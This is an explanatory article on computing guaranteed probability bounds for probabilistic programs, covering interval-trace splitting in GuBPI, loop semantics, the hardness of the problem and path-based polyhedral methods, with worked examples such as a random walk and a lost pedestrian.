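# Guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the posterior probabilities of probabilistic programs

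## What a certified probability bound is

A probabilistic program is a computer program that has the usual assignments, branches and loops but can also sample values from probability distributions as it runs. Many languages also have an instruction for recording evidence, so a program can describe both a random process and observations about it. People mostly use these programs to calculate how likely the process is to end in a particular state, how the evidence changes that likelihood, or what a variable's average value is.

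A certified bound is a number proved to lie above or below the true answer to such a question. The proof concerns the program's mathematical meaning, so the bound has no statistical error probability. An upper and a lower bound on the same quantity enclose the true value, and the difference between them is called the gap. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024) name two uses for such bounds in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*. Engineers can cap the probability that a system reaches an unsafe state, and statisticians can check the output of approximate inference software, which sometimes contains errors that are not apparent.

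### Traces, weights and the posterior

*On Iteration in Discrete Probabilistic Programming* (Torres-Ruiz, Piedeleu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. It rains with probability 0.1, and trains run late with probability 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 otherwise. The problem is to find the probability of rain given that the trains are late.

```
rain := flip(0.1)
if rain then late := flip(0.7) else late := flip(0.3)
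observe late
return rain
```

The `observe` line discards every run in which the trains are on time. Rainy runs with late trains have probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and dry runs with late trains have probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. These probabilities are unnormalised, meaning that each is the total weighted probability of the runs that end in the given event, before correcting for the discarded runs. Their sum, 0.34, is the normalising constant, which for yes-or-no evidence is the probability of the evidence. Dividing an unnormalised probability by this constant gives the posterior probability, which for rain is 0.07/0.34, or about 0.21.

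With continuous variables, a program can have uncountably many runs, so an integral replaces the sum over runs. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) sets up this integral by treating every random draw as a uniform number between 0 and 1, which can be transformed to produce other distributions. For instance, a coin with bias p lands heads when the draw is at most p. The list of numbers drawn in one run is the trace, s = ⟨r₁, …, rₙ⟩. Once the trace is fixed, the program is deterministic, and it either stops after using exactly those n numbers, with a return value val(s), or it does not.

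Each run also carries a weight, wt(s), which starts at 1. A yes-or-no observation multiplies the weight by 1 or 0. An observation of a continuous measurement multiplies it by the probability density of the measured value. Traces on which the program fails to stop get weight 0. The unnormalised probability that the result lies in a set U is then

μ(U) = ∫ wt(s) · [val(s) ∈ U] ds

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The integral covers traces of every length: for each n it is an ordinary integral over the n-dimensional unit cube, and the results for all n add up. The normalising constant Z is μ of the set of all possible results, and the posterior probability of U is μ(U)/Z, which makes sense only when Z is positive and finite.

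Beutner and colleagues' running example illustrates a single trace. A pedestrian is lost on a long road, at a uniformly random distance of up to 3 km from home, and walks random distances of up to 1 km in random directions until she gets home. Her step counter then reads 1.1 km, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.1 km. The problem is to infer where she started. On the trace ⟨0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8⟩ she starts at 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 km. She walks 0.2 km away from home (0.4 is below one half, which means "away") and then 0.7 km towards it (0.8 is above), which takes her past her door and brings the total to 0.9 km. The trace's weight is the density of a normal distribution with mean 1.1 and standard deviation 0.1 at the point 0.9, which is about 0.54. A trace with a total distance of exactly 1.1 km would have weight 3.99, so weights are not probabilities. Z is not a probability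 either when the evidence is continuous.

Traces with the same branch decisions share a path. The train program has two paths, and the pedestrian program has infinitely many. In *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, Saad (2026) writes the normalising constant as a sum over paths. Each path contributes its probability times the average weight of the runs that take it.

Saad also shows that continuous evidence can make the posterior mean something other than what the programmer intended. In one of his programs, a fair coin decides whether a second variable is uniform between 0 and 1 or is itself a fair coin flip with values 0 and 1. The program then observes that the second variable equals exactly 1. A uniform draw equals exactly 1 with probability zero, so the posterior probability that the second variable is a coin flip should be 1. The program's weights instead make it 1/3,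 because they compare a density of 1 with a probability of 1/2. A certified bound on this program would correctly enclose 1/3, even though that is the wrong answer to the statistical question. Other programs have no posterior because their normalising constant is infinite, such as one that draws x from a standard normal distribution and multiplies its weight by e^(x²). Yes-or-no observations of positive probability cause neither problem.

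A simpler program, with no observations, will serve as a test case for methods that handle continuous variables. Call it the triangle event:

```
x := uniform(0, 1)
y := uniform(0, 1)
return x + y ≤ 1/2
```

Every trace is a point in the unit square and every weight is 1, so the integral is an area. The points with x + y ≤ 1/2 form a right triangle with two sides of length 1/2, so the probability is exactly 1/8. This example doesn't need a certified bound, but it is useful because the answer is known and because the triangle has a slanted edge, which is awkward for methods that cut the square into boxes, such as those based on interval traces.

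### Loops, and the walk

The second test case has a loop and a rare bad outcome. Call it the walk:

```
position := 1
while 0 < position < 20:
    if flip(1/4) then position := position + 1
    else position := position − 1
return position = 20
```

The walk stops at 0, which counts as safe, or at 20, which counts as harm. It drifts downwards and nearly always stops at 0. But it can stay between 0 and 20 for any number of steps, so listing every path would never finish.

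What gives the loop a definite meaning anyway is an equation: either the loop stops now, or it does one iteration and continues. Write h(i) for the probability of harm when the loop begins at position i. At 0 and 20 the loop stops at once, which gives h(0) = 0 and h(20) = 1. Everywhere in between,

h(i) = ¼ · h(i + 1) + ¾ · h(i − 1).

This one can be solved by hand. Rearranged, it becomes h(i + 1) − h(i) = 3 · (h(i) − h(i − 1)), so each increment is three times the one before. The first increment is h(1) itself, since h(0) = 0. The twenty increments must add up to 1, and therefore h(1) · (1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁹) = h(1) · (3²⁰ − 1)/2 = 1. The harm probability from the starting position is

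h(1) = 2/(3²⁰ − 1) = 2/3,486,784,400 ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

That is simple arithmetic, and it matches the textbook formula for the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler bets one coin at a time until he goes broke or reaches a target.

For a general loop, let W(σ) be the unnormalised probability of some event when the loop begins in state σ. If the loop stops in σ, W(σ) is 1 if σ belongs to the event and 0 otherwise. If the loop continues, W(σ) is the weighted average of W(σ′) over the states σ′ that one iteration can lead to. Zaiser and colleagues write the same equation for whole distributions, where the loop's output is the part of the input that stops immediately plus the loop's output on whatever the rest becomes after one iteration.

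Such an equation can have several solutions, and the least of them is the meaning of the loop. If we remove the barrier at 20 and reverse the odds, so that the walk moves up with probability 3/4 and down with 1/4, then the probability W(i) of ever reaching 0 from position i satisfies W(i) = ¾ · W(i + 1) + ¼ · W(i − 1) with W(0) = 1. Both the constant 1 and (1/3)^i solve this equation. The second is correct, so from position 1 the walk reaches 0 with probability 1/3 and otherwise continues for ever. The least solution is the right one because only finished runs count. To approximate it, we can start with W = 0 everywhere and repeatedly substitute the current values into the right-hand side. Each round adds the runs that need one more iteration to finish, and the values increase towards the least solution without ever passing it.

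Observations inside a loop fit the same scheme. Zaiser and colleagues use a puzzle by Elchanan Mossel, in which someone throws a die until it shows a 6, and we must find the expected number of throws given that every throw was even. Let f be the probability that the observation fails at some point. A throw is odd with probability 1/2, in which case the observation fails, and shows 2 or 4 with probability 1/3, in which case the loop starts again. So f = 1/2 + f/3, which gives f = 3/4 and a normalising constant of 1 - f = 1/4. The posterior probability that the game lasts one throw is then (1/6)/(1/4) = 2/3, and the expected number of throws is 3/2. Most people treat the puzzle as a die with only the faces 2, 4 and 6, for which the answer would be 3. They forget that a long game has more chances to produce an odd number, so short games are more likely once we know that every throw was even.

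The walk and the die game both stop with probability 1, a property called almost sure termination. Without it, probability can be lost to runs that never end, and observations can make the loss worse. *Exact Bayesian Inference for Loopy Probabilistic Programs* (Klinkenberg, Blumenthal et al., 2023) describes a loop that flips a fair coin, exits on tails, and observes heads in every round. The only run that satisfies the observations flips heads forever, so the normalising constant is zero and there is no posterior to bound.

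### Why not compute the exact answer, or simulate?

Exact inference returns the posterior itself, as a formula or a table, so bounds are unnecessary where it works. Simulation works on far more programs but gives weaker assurance. Without evidence, running the program many times gives an estimate with error bars, which are right only with some stated probability, say 95%. With evidence, practitioners use more elaborate samplers, many of which eventually approach the correct distribution, but with no indication of how long that takes. When Beutner and colleagues gave the pedestrian program to two standard samplers, the histograms plainly disagreed. Their certified bounds were tight enough to show that one histogram, from the Pyro system, was wrong. According to Zaiser and colleagues, Pyro seems to assume that every run draws the same number of random values, which is not true of the pedestrian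 program. Simulation also has difficulty with rare events, such as the walk ending in harm, which happens about once in 1.7 billion runs. Certified bounds are as certain as exact inference, but they give a range instead of a single number.

Meeting that demand can take a lot of computation even for finite programs. Suppose a program flips n fair coins and returns whether some logical formula holds of the results. The probability of "true" is the number of satisfying combinations divided by 2ⁿ, so computing it exactly means counting those combinations, and no known algorithm does that efficiently for arbitrary formulas. Torres-Ruiz and colleagues cite earlier work showing that exact inference for programs with only Boolean variables is #P-complete, which places it among the hardest counting problems. For Dice, a language for finite discrete programs that also has functions, *Scaling Exact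 Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (2020) proves that inference is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. These are worst-case results, and the same paper reports that Dice is often very fast in practice because real programs have structure it can exploit.

The problem already takes a lot of computation without loops, and loops make it undecidable. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) proves this with a program that flips a fair coin. On heads, it sets a variable v to 1, and on tails, it runs some ordinary program Q and then sets v to 1. The expected value of v is 1 if Q halts and 1/2 if Q runs forever, so a method that computed every expected value exactly would solve the halting problem.

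The same paper shows that upper bounds are harder to find than lower bounds. An algorithm can find lower bounds by simulating all possible coin sequences for longer and longer and adding up the contributions of the runs that have finished. The total will eventually pass any number below the true value. No such procedure exists for upper bounds in general, because a finite amount of simulation cannot rule out a large contribution from runs still in progress. For example, a program might pick an input for Q at random, giving every input some positive probability, and then run Q on it. This program stops with probability 1 exactly when Q halts on every input. Certifying a stopping probability below 1 therefore means certifying that Q runs forever on some input, and no algorithm can do that in every case where it is true.

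Upper bounds can still be computed by simulation when a program stops with probability 1 and the quantity of interest is itself a probability. The unfinished runs can then add at most their own total probability, which shrinks to zero as the simulation goes on. Expectations have no such cap. In the construction behind Kaminski and Katoen's theorem on upper bounds, the program stops with probability 1, and the difficulty comes from a variable that can grow without limit.

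Exact methods can still succeed on particular classes of programs, and researchers keep enlarging those classes. Klinkenberg and colleagues handle many loops exactly if someone supplies a suitable invariant, which in their work is a loop-free program that the tool can prove equivalent to the loop. Geißler and Winkler (2025), in *Probabilistic Programming Meets Automata Theory*, use weighted automata for a restricted class of discrete programs. But *noDice* (2026) reports that Dice and PSI, two established exact tools, can only approximate an unbounded loop by a bounded one. According to *Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2026), no known exact system covers continuous sampling, unbounded recursion and functions that take other functions as arguments in one program.

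### Sound, convergent and tight enough

A bounding method must be sound, meaning that the true value always lies between the bounds it returns, however early the user stops it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since the interval from 0 to 1 is sound for every probability. Zaiser and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which they follow the die game through only a few rounds, bound the rest crudely, and find that the posterior probability of a single throw is between 1/2 and 5/4. This interval contains the true value, 2/3, but the upper bound is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The bound is this loose because the calculation divides by a normalising constant that is itself known only to within bounds.

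The bounds should also converge, meaning that the gap between them shrinks towards zero as the method does more work. Convergence theorems hold only under certain conditions, usually including that the program terminates almost surely, and they give little information about how fast the gap shrinks. Beutner and colleagues prove convergence for a very broad class of programs, but report that their tool performs poorly when a program draws many random values, because the number of paths and boxes to examine grows exponentially.

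How small the gap must be depends on the question. Suppose a safety requirement sets a harm threshold, the largest probability of the harmful outcome that it allows. If the threshold is 10⁻³, an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ is enough to prove that the walk meets the requirement, even though that bound is more than a hundred thousand times the true probability. If the threshold is 10⁻⁹, the upper bound can be at most about 1.7 times the true probability. Neither proof uses the lower bound. If the threshold is 10⁻¹⁰, however, the walk fails the requirement, and only a lower bound above 10⁻¹⁰ can prove that it does.

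A convergent method will eventually determine whether a probability is above or below any threshold that differs from its true value. If the threshold equals the true value, the method may never reach an answer. For example, the triangle event has probability 1/8. A method that covers the triangle with ever smaller boxes returns upper bounds that approach 1/8 but always stay slightly above it, so it never confirms that the probability is at most 1/8.

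## Splitting random choices into intervals

Small boxes can enclose the triangle as tightly as we like, and boxes can enclose the runs of any program in the same way. Beutner and colleagues split the range of each random draw into intervals, so one interval per draw describes a box of traces. Running the program once on that box gives a range for the results and a range for the weights of all the traces in it. Adding up the boxes gives upper and lower bounds on both the unnormalised probability of an event and the normalising constant, and bounds on the posterior follow by division.

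### Running a program on a box

Interval arithmetic is ordinary arithmetic on ranges. The sum [a, b] + [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], because the smallest sum comes from the two smallest numbers and the largest sum from the two largest. The difference [a, b] − [c, d] is [a − d, b − c], because subtracting a larger number gives a smaller result. The product [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. An increasing function f, such as the exponential, takes [a, b] to [f(a), f(b)].

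A list of intervals, one for each draw, is called an interval trace. The pedestrian's trace ⟨0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8⟩ lies inside this one, for example:

⟨[0.10, 0.12], [0.20, 0.25], [0, 0.5], [0.70, 0.75], [0.6, 1]⟩

On this interval trace, she starts between 0.30 and 0.36 km from home. Every number in [0, 0.5] means "away", so she walks 0.20 to 0.25 km away and reaches a position in [0.50, 0.61]. Every number in [0.6, 1] means "towards", so she walks 0.70 to 0.75 km back, to a position in [−0.25, −0.09]. That range lies entirely past her door, so all of these runs stop here. Her total distance is in [0.9, 1.0], and the density of the step counter's reading, 1.1 km, is between 0.54 and 2.42.

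The probability that the draws land in the box is its volume, the product of its five widths, 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 10⁻⁵. The runs in this box therefore contribute between 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.42 × 10⁻⁵ to the unnormalised probability that she started between 0.30 and 0.36 km from home.

The method is sound because, for every ordinary trace in a box, the true result and weight lie in the computed ranges. Beutner and colleagues prove this one program step at a time. The ranges can be wider than necessary. If the program cannot finish on a box, or the computed ranges don't determine which branch it takes, they set the result to [−∞, ∞] and the weight to [0, ∞], which is correct but uninformative.

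### The two sums

Write vol(t) for the volume of an interval trace t, and val(t) and wt(t) for its ranges of results and weights. The bounds on the unnormalised probability μ(U) of an event U are

lower(U) = Σ vol(t) · min wt(t) · [val(t) ⊆ U]

upper(U) = Σ vol(t) · max wt(t) · [val(t) ∩ U ≠ ∅]

where each sum goes over a chosen set of interval traces. The lower bound counts a box only if all its results are certain to be in U, and gives it the smallest weight it could have. The upper bound counts a box if any of its results might be in U, and gives it the largest weight.

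The lower bound is valid only if the boxes don't overlap, since otherwise it would count some runs twice. For example, if we cover the range of a program's single draw with [0, 0.6] and [0.3, 1], the volumes sum to 1.3, so the lower bound on the probability of getting any result at all would be 1.3. Boxes may share an edge, because an edge has no volume. For the lower bound, the boxes may also leave gaps, since omitting a box only makes the sum smaller.

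For the upper bound, the boxes may overlap, since that only makes the sum larger, but they must cover everything, because a run outside all of them might end in U. Runs can have different lengths, so Beutner and colleagues define coverage using infinite sequences of draws. An interval trace covers every infinite sequence that begins inside it, and together the traces must cover all infinite sequences except a set of probability zero. One of their examples uses interval traces made of any number of copies of [1/2, 1] followed by [0, 1/2]. The volumes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, adding up to 1, and the only sequences left out are those that stay above 1/2 forever. If the last interval is [0, 1/3] instead, the volumes add up to only 2/3, so the traces miss a third of the probability.

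### The triangle event on a grid

To apply the formulas to the triangle event, let the program return x + y and let U be the interval [0, 1/2]. Cut the unit square into a 10 by 10 grid and number the columns i and the rows j from 0 to 9. In cell (i, j), the sum x + y lies between (i + j)/10 and (i + j + 2)/10. The sum is always at most 1/2 in the 10 cells with i + j ≤ 3, so the lower bound is 0.10. It can be at most 1/2 in the 21 cells with i + j ≤ 5, but six of these touch the triangle only at a corner, which has no area. Dropping those six gives an upper bound of 0.15. The true value, 0.125, is halfway between the two bounds.

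The lower bound on the opposite event, x + y > 1/2, is 0.85. The two lower bounds add up to 0.95 instead of 1, because the five cells that the slanted edge crosses count towards neither event. Someone who needs a bound on a large event should therefore compute it directly instead of adding up bounds on its parts.

On an n by n grid with n even, the edge crosses n/2 cells of area 1/n², so the gap is 1/(2n). High precision therefore requires many cells. A gap of 10⁻⁹ requires n = 5 × 10⁸, or 2.5 × 10¹⁷ cells, which would take about eight years to check at a billion cells a second.

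Most of that work is wasted, since nearly all the cells are far from the edge. Adaptive splitting starts with large boxes and subdivides only the undecided ones. If we cut an undecided square of the triangle problem into quarters, one quarter is inside the triangle, one is outside, and two are still undecided. The number of undecided squares therefore doubles each time their width halves, whereas the number of cells in a full grid quadruples. By similar counting, a gap of 10⁻⁹ takes about 8 × 10⁸ boxes, roughly 300 million times fewer than the uniform grid needs.

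A better choice of boxes can't improve on this by much. N boxes inside the triangle always leave at least 1/(N + 1) of its area uncovered, so a lower bound within 10⁻⁹ of the true probability takes about 1.25 × 10⁸ boxes. The slanted edge causes the difficulty. If the event were x ≤ 1/2 and y ≤ 1/2, one box would match it exactly.

The savings from adaptive splitting matter less as the number of draws grows. With d draws and n intervals for each, a uniform grid has nᵈ boxes. The boundary of an event usually has one dimension fewer than the space of draws, so adaptive splitting still needs about nᵈ⁻¹ boxes. With ten draws and 100 intervals for each, it reduces the number of boxes from 10²⁰ to about 10¹⁸. Continuous evidence reduces the savings further, because the weight varies inside nearly every box. If the weight is an increasing function f of a single draw, n equal intervals leave a gap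 of (f(1) − f(0))/n between the upper and lower bounds, and every interval over which f rises contributes to it. Beutner and colleagues leave better ways of splitting to future work.

### When the bounds converge

Branches cause another problem. If the triangle program tests whether x + y ≤ 1/2 and returns "yes" or "no", the result is undetermined on cells that the edge crosses. The basic rules give those cells a weight of [0, ∞], so the upper bound is infinite on every finite grid. The implementation instead follows both branches and multiplies each weight by [0, 1], since either branch might not be taken. This gives finite upper bounds, but they can be loose. If one branch has weight 50 and the other 100, the result is [0, 150] instead of the correct [50, 100]. Beutner and colleagues describe a tighter rule, but it has to keep many intermediate results in memory.

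By the completeness theorem, splitting finely enough can make the bounds as tight as desired if the program terminates almost surely and two assumptions hold. For any interval U of results and any ε > 0, there is then a countable set of interval traces, without overlaps and covering everything, for which upper(U) is at most μ(U) + ε and lower(U) is at least μ(U) − ε. The proof deals with each path separately. It fills the path's region with boxes on which the weight is continuous and then, as in Riemann integration, divides these into smaller boxes until the smallest and largest weights in each are close together.

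The first assumption limits how often a program can use the same drawn value. For example, a program that draws s and returns 0 if s − s ≤ 0, and 1 otherwise, always returns 0. But interval arithmetic treats the two copies of s as unrelated numbers from the same range, so for s in [0.4, 0.5] it computes s − s as [−0.1, 0.1]. Smaller intervals give a narrower range, but it always contains both positive and negative numbers. Interval arithmetic therefore can't determine the result of the test, and the bounds on the probability of returning 0 stay at 0 and 1 however small the intervals are.

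To exclude such cases, Beutner and colleagues allow each drawn value to appear at most once in each branch condition, in each observation, and in the returned value. A value can still appear in several of these places, and they report that most examples in the literature meet the condition, including the pedestrian. Repeated use is less harmful outside branch conditions. Suppose two observations multiply the weight by s and by 1 − s. For s in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives a weight in [0, 1], although s(1 − s) never exceeds 1/4. For s in [0.50, 0.51], it gives [0.245, 0.255], which is close to the true range.

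The second assumption is that each built-in function is continuous on boxes that together fill its domain. The inputs that give an output in a particular interval must also form a countable union of boxes, apart from a set of volume zero. The triangle meets this requirement because infinitely many ever smaller squares can fill it. Linear functions and the exponential satisfy the assumption, and so does multiplication if we remove the point (0, 0) from its domain. Combinations of the functions must satisfy it too. An earlier proof by Beutner and Ong about termination assumed that they would, and the 2022 paper corrects this mistake.

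The theorem allows infinitely many boxes. Finitely many are enough to bring the lower bound as close as we like, but the upper bound can fail completely with a finite number, as in this program:

```
threshold := 1
while uniform(0, 1) ≤ threshold:
    threshold := threshold / 2
    multiply the weight by 2
```

A run that goes round the loop n times has weight 2ⁿ. Long runs are rare enough that the normalising constant is finite, about 3.64. But if a finite set of interval traces covers every run, at least one must contain runs with arbitrarily large weights, so the upper bound is infinite. This can't happen if all the evidence is yes-or-no, because no weight is more than 1.

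### Closing off recursion

A practical tool has to stop after finitely many steps, when some runs of a recursive program are still in progress. The basic rules give those runs a weight of [0, ∞], which makes the upper bound infinite even when the true weights are small. Beutner and colleagues avoid this with a weight-aware interval type system. An ordinary type might record that a function takes a number and returns a number. A type in their system also records that if the argument is in [a, b], every call that finishes returns a value in [c, d] and multiplies the weight by a factor in [e, f].

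To find such ranges for a recursive function, we guess them for the recursive calls and check that the whole function then stays within them. For example, the pedestrian's walk function returns the distance she still has to cover. We guess that each recursive call returns a value in [0, ∞] and multiplies the weight by exactly 1. The function returns either 0 or the length of one step plus the result of a recursive call, and both are in [0, ∞]. It makes no observations, so it also multiplies the weight by 1. The guess is therefore correct for every walk that finishes.

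GuBPI, the tool that implements the method, finds the ranges automatically. It starts with small intervals and enlarges them until they are consistent with the program. This could go on forever. For example, if a variable starts at 0 and increases by 1 in each call, its range would grow from [0, 0] to [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on. To prevent this, GuBPI uses a standard technique called widening, which moves an endpoint to infinity as soon as it starts to grow. This ensures that the search ends, though sometimes with a range too wide to be informative.

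GuBPI first executes the program with symbols in place of the random draws, following both sides of every branch up to a depth that the user chooses. It then replaces each remaining recursive call with an unknown value and an unknown weight factor, both within the ranges given by the call's type. This leaves finitely many paths. Finally, the tool splits each path into boxes and computes the two sums.

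This works well on the pedestrian program because of the step counter. Suppose the tool abandons a walk after 1.5 km. The total distance is then in [1.5, ∞], where the density of a reading of 1.1 km is at most 0.0013, so the abandoned walk adds very little to the upper bound. Only unfinished walks that are still short can add much, and these quickly become rare as the number of steps grows. The probability that ten random steps add up to no more than 1.1 km is less than one in a million (by the standard formula for sums of uniform variables). But each additional step adds two draws and doubles the number of possible sequences of directions.

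The walk with barriers at 0 and 20 has no evidence to help in this way. The types allow an unfinished run to end at 20, so its entire probability counts towards the upper bound on harm. Beutner and colleagues say that one limitation of the method is that a type gives one interval for the result and no information about how probability is distributed within it.

### Experiments

Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI with the exact inference tool PSI. On twelve small discrete programs, GuBPI's upper and lower bounds were equal and matched PSI's answers. GuBPI took between 0.18 and 1.92 seconds per program, and PSI took at most 0.14 seconds.

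Programs with unbounded loops or recursion show the method's purpose more clearly. PSI's collection includes several loops cut off after a fixed number of iterations, and the cut-off can change the posterior. In one case it creates a spike at 10, the maximum number of iterations. GuBPI bounded the original, unbounded loop in 112 seconds. It took one to three minutes on each of three other recursive programs, including a random walk whose steps grow as it moves further away.

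The pedestrian program was the hardest, partly because its expected running time is infinite. GuBPI took 84 minutes to bound the posterior of the starting point, using a variant that splits sums of draws instead of individual draws. The faulty Pyro histogram came from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to decide where to move next and took about an hour to produce 10,000 samples. The histogram from importance sampling, a simpler method, stayed within the bounds.

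The researchers had to stop every walk after 10 km for Pyro to run. This cutoff doesn't explain the discrepancy, since a walk that long has a weight below 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰. The paper claims that only guaranteed bounds recognise the wrong samples with certainty. That is slightly too strong, because although the bounds remove the uncertainty about the true posterior, the histogram still has sampling error and could fall outside correct bounds by chance.

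Statisticians already have a general way to test samplers, called simulation-based calibration. It draws a parameter from its prior distribution, simulates data using that parameter, and gives the data to the sampler. It then records where the original parameter ranks among the samples that come back. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common, and an uneven pattern indicates a fault. Beutner and colleagues compared the time this takes with GuBPI's on three models where Pyro's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives wrong results:

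| Model | GuBPI | Simulation-based calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, one dimension | 39 seconds | 1 hour |
| Gaussian mixture, two dimensions | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Pedestrian | 1.5 hours | more than 300 hours (estimate) |

The mixture's posterior has several separate peaks, and the sampler finds only one of them. Calibration detected this fault in both versions. Adding a second dimension increased GuBPI's running time by a factor of about 370 and calibration's by only 50%, so GuBPI lost its speed advantage at two dimensions. The last figure for calibration is an extrapolation. A 32-hour run was inconclusive because successive samples were too similar, and the recommended correction would have made the run at least ten times longer.

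Calibration tests a sampler on many simulated data sets, but because the number of simulations is limited, it may miss errors confined to improbable regions. GuBPI bounds the posterior only for the data set written into the program, but its bounds hold in improbable regions too. They can also be used without a sampler, which is necessary for certifying the program itself.

Later work has mostly moved away from splitting draws. Two of the three authors also worked on the follow-up by Zaiser and colleagues, which handles only discrete programs. These programs have no continuous draws to split, and the main difficulty is handling loops. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) extends posterior inference from a program's final result to its whole execution. A user can then ask how likely it is, given the evidence, that a run never entered an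 unsafe state, and an algorithm searches for a proof certificate to support the answer.

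## Enumerating program paths and measuring polyhedra

The triangle's slanted edge, which boxes fit badly, already appears in the program as the formula x + y = 1/2. The conditions x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1/2 define a right triangle with area 1/8, so one area calculation replaces the whole grid of boxes.

### From branches to polyhedra

Symbolic execution, which is also GuBPI's first stage, collects such conditions automatically. It stores every variable as a formula over symbols α₁, α₂ and so on, which stand for the random draws. For each side of a branch, it records the condition the draws must satisfy for the program to take that side. The conditions along one path make up its path condition.

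If the conditions are linear, the draws that satisfy them form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces and one dimension for each draw. When the draws are uniform between 0 and 1, the volume of the polyhedron is the probability of the path. To find the probability that the program takes the path and an event occurs, we add the event's condition and compute the volume of the smaller region.

Beutner and colleagues work through one path of the pedestrian program, on which she first walks towards home without reaching it and then walks away. She starts at 3α₁, and each step uses one draw for its length and one for its direction. The path condition is

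3α₁ > 0, α₃ > 1/2, 3α₁ − α₂ > 0, α₅ ≤ 1/2.

The two conditions on directions each hold with probability 1/2, and 3α₁ > α₂ holds with probability 5/6. This five-dimensional polyhedron therefore has volume 5/24, which is the fraction of all runs that begin this way.

When the inputs are integers, counting points replaces measuring volume. *Probabilistic Symbolic Execution* (Geldenhuys, Dwyer and Visser, 2012) added probabilities to a symbolic execution tool for Java. It used a program called LattE to count the integer points in each polyhedron, then divided by the number of possible inputs. One example program takes three integers and reports whether they are the sides of an equilateral, isosceles or scalene triangle, or of no triangle. If each integer is drawn uniformly from −1000 to 1000, the probability of "equilateral" is 1000/2001³, or about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, so random testing would produce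 such an input about once in eight million runs.

The researchers then compared four versions of this program on inputs from 0 to 2³⁰. Two correct versions returned "scalene" with probability 0.499, and the version printed in the paper returned it with probability 0.167. The printed code reverses a comparison, with `a+c>=b` instead of `a+c<=b`. It therefore returns "scalene" only when b > a + c, in which case no triangle exists. For three large random numbers that happens with probability 1/6, which matches the tool's figure. The paper instead attributes the fault to sums that exceed Java's largest integer, but three different inputs in this range can't produce such a sum.

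### Leaving some paths out

A program with a loop can have infinitely many paths, and no tool can measure them all. Sankaranarayanan, Chakarov and Gulwani (2013), in *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs*, showed how to bound a probability for the whole program using a finite selection of paths. For each selected path i, let Pᵢ be the polyhedron of its path condition and Eᵢ the part of it where the event occurs. Given lower and upper bounds on these volumes, the bounds for the program are

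lower = Σ low(Eᵢ)

upper = Σ up(Eᵢ) + c, where c = 1 − Σ low(Pᵢ).

The number c is an upper bound on the probability that a run takes none of the selected paths. Nothing is known about those runs, so the upper bound on the event's probability is computed as if the event occurs on all of them, and the lower bound as if it occurs on none.

For example, the walk's shortest path goes straight down to 0 and has probability 3/4. Nine paths of at most seven steps end at 0, with a total probability of 0.968. Harm occurs on none of them, so the probability of harm is between 0 and 0.032. These bounds are correct, but the upper bound is more than fifty million times the true value.

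Paths can be selected at random. Beutner and colleagues describe the 2013 tool's way of reducing the number of paths as stochastic. The simplest such procedure would run the program many times and keep every path that occurs. It would find the likely paths quickly, since a path with probability 0.01 has only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of being missed in 1,000 runs.

The result is still certified because chance affects only which paths are on the list. The probabilities of these paths come from bounds on the volumes of their polyhedra, not from how often the paths occurred in simulation. If the simulation misses a likely path, c is large and the interval is wide, but the interval still contains the true probability.

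*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 2013 tool again uses boxes to bound the volumes. It fits boxes inside a polyhedron for the lower bound and puts boxes around it for the upper bound. With a single box of each kind, the bounds for the triangle event are 1/16 and 1/4. The upper bounds for different paths can add up to more than 1, because the outer boxes may overlap. If the program branches on x + y ≤ 1/2, the smallest box around one region has area 1/4 and the smallest box around the other is the whole unit square, so the upper bounds add up to 1.25.

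The tool accepts only uniform draws, linear conditions and programs without observations. The rule for unnormalised probabilities would still hold with yes-or-no observations, because a run with weight 0 or 1 can't contribute more than its own probability. Beutner and colleagues point out that it would fail with continuous evidence, because the weights on the unexplored paths may have no upper limit, which is why GuBPI needs its interval types.

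### Boxes found by a solver

Albarghouthi and colleagues built FairSquare, a tool that checks whether decision-making programs treat groups of people equally. It combines a program that draws a random person from a population with one that decides something about that person, such as whether to hire them. It then tries to prove that the hiring rate for a minority, divided by the rate for everyone else, is above some number such as 0.9. Bounds on this ratio are enough, because the program passes if the lower bound exceeds 0.9 and fails if the upper bound is below 0.9.

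FairSquare translates the whole program into one logical formula φ about the draws, instead of listing its paths. It then writes a second formula whose solutions are boxes. A box with lower corner l and upper corner u is a solution if every point x with l ≤ x ≤ u satisfies φ. For the triangle event, this simplifies to

0 ≤ l₁ ≤ u₁, 0 ≤ l₂ ≤ u₂, u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1/2.

An SMT solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a logical formula, finds one such box. FairSquare adds the box's probability to the lower bound, requires later boxes not to overlap it, and runs the solver again. To get an upper bound, it does the same for the opposite event and subtracts the total from 1. The draws can be non-uniform, because the probability of a box is a product of differences between values of cumulative distribution functions. The conditions may also contain polynomials, so the regions can have curved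 faces.

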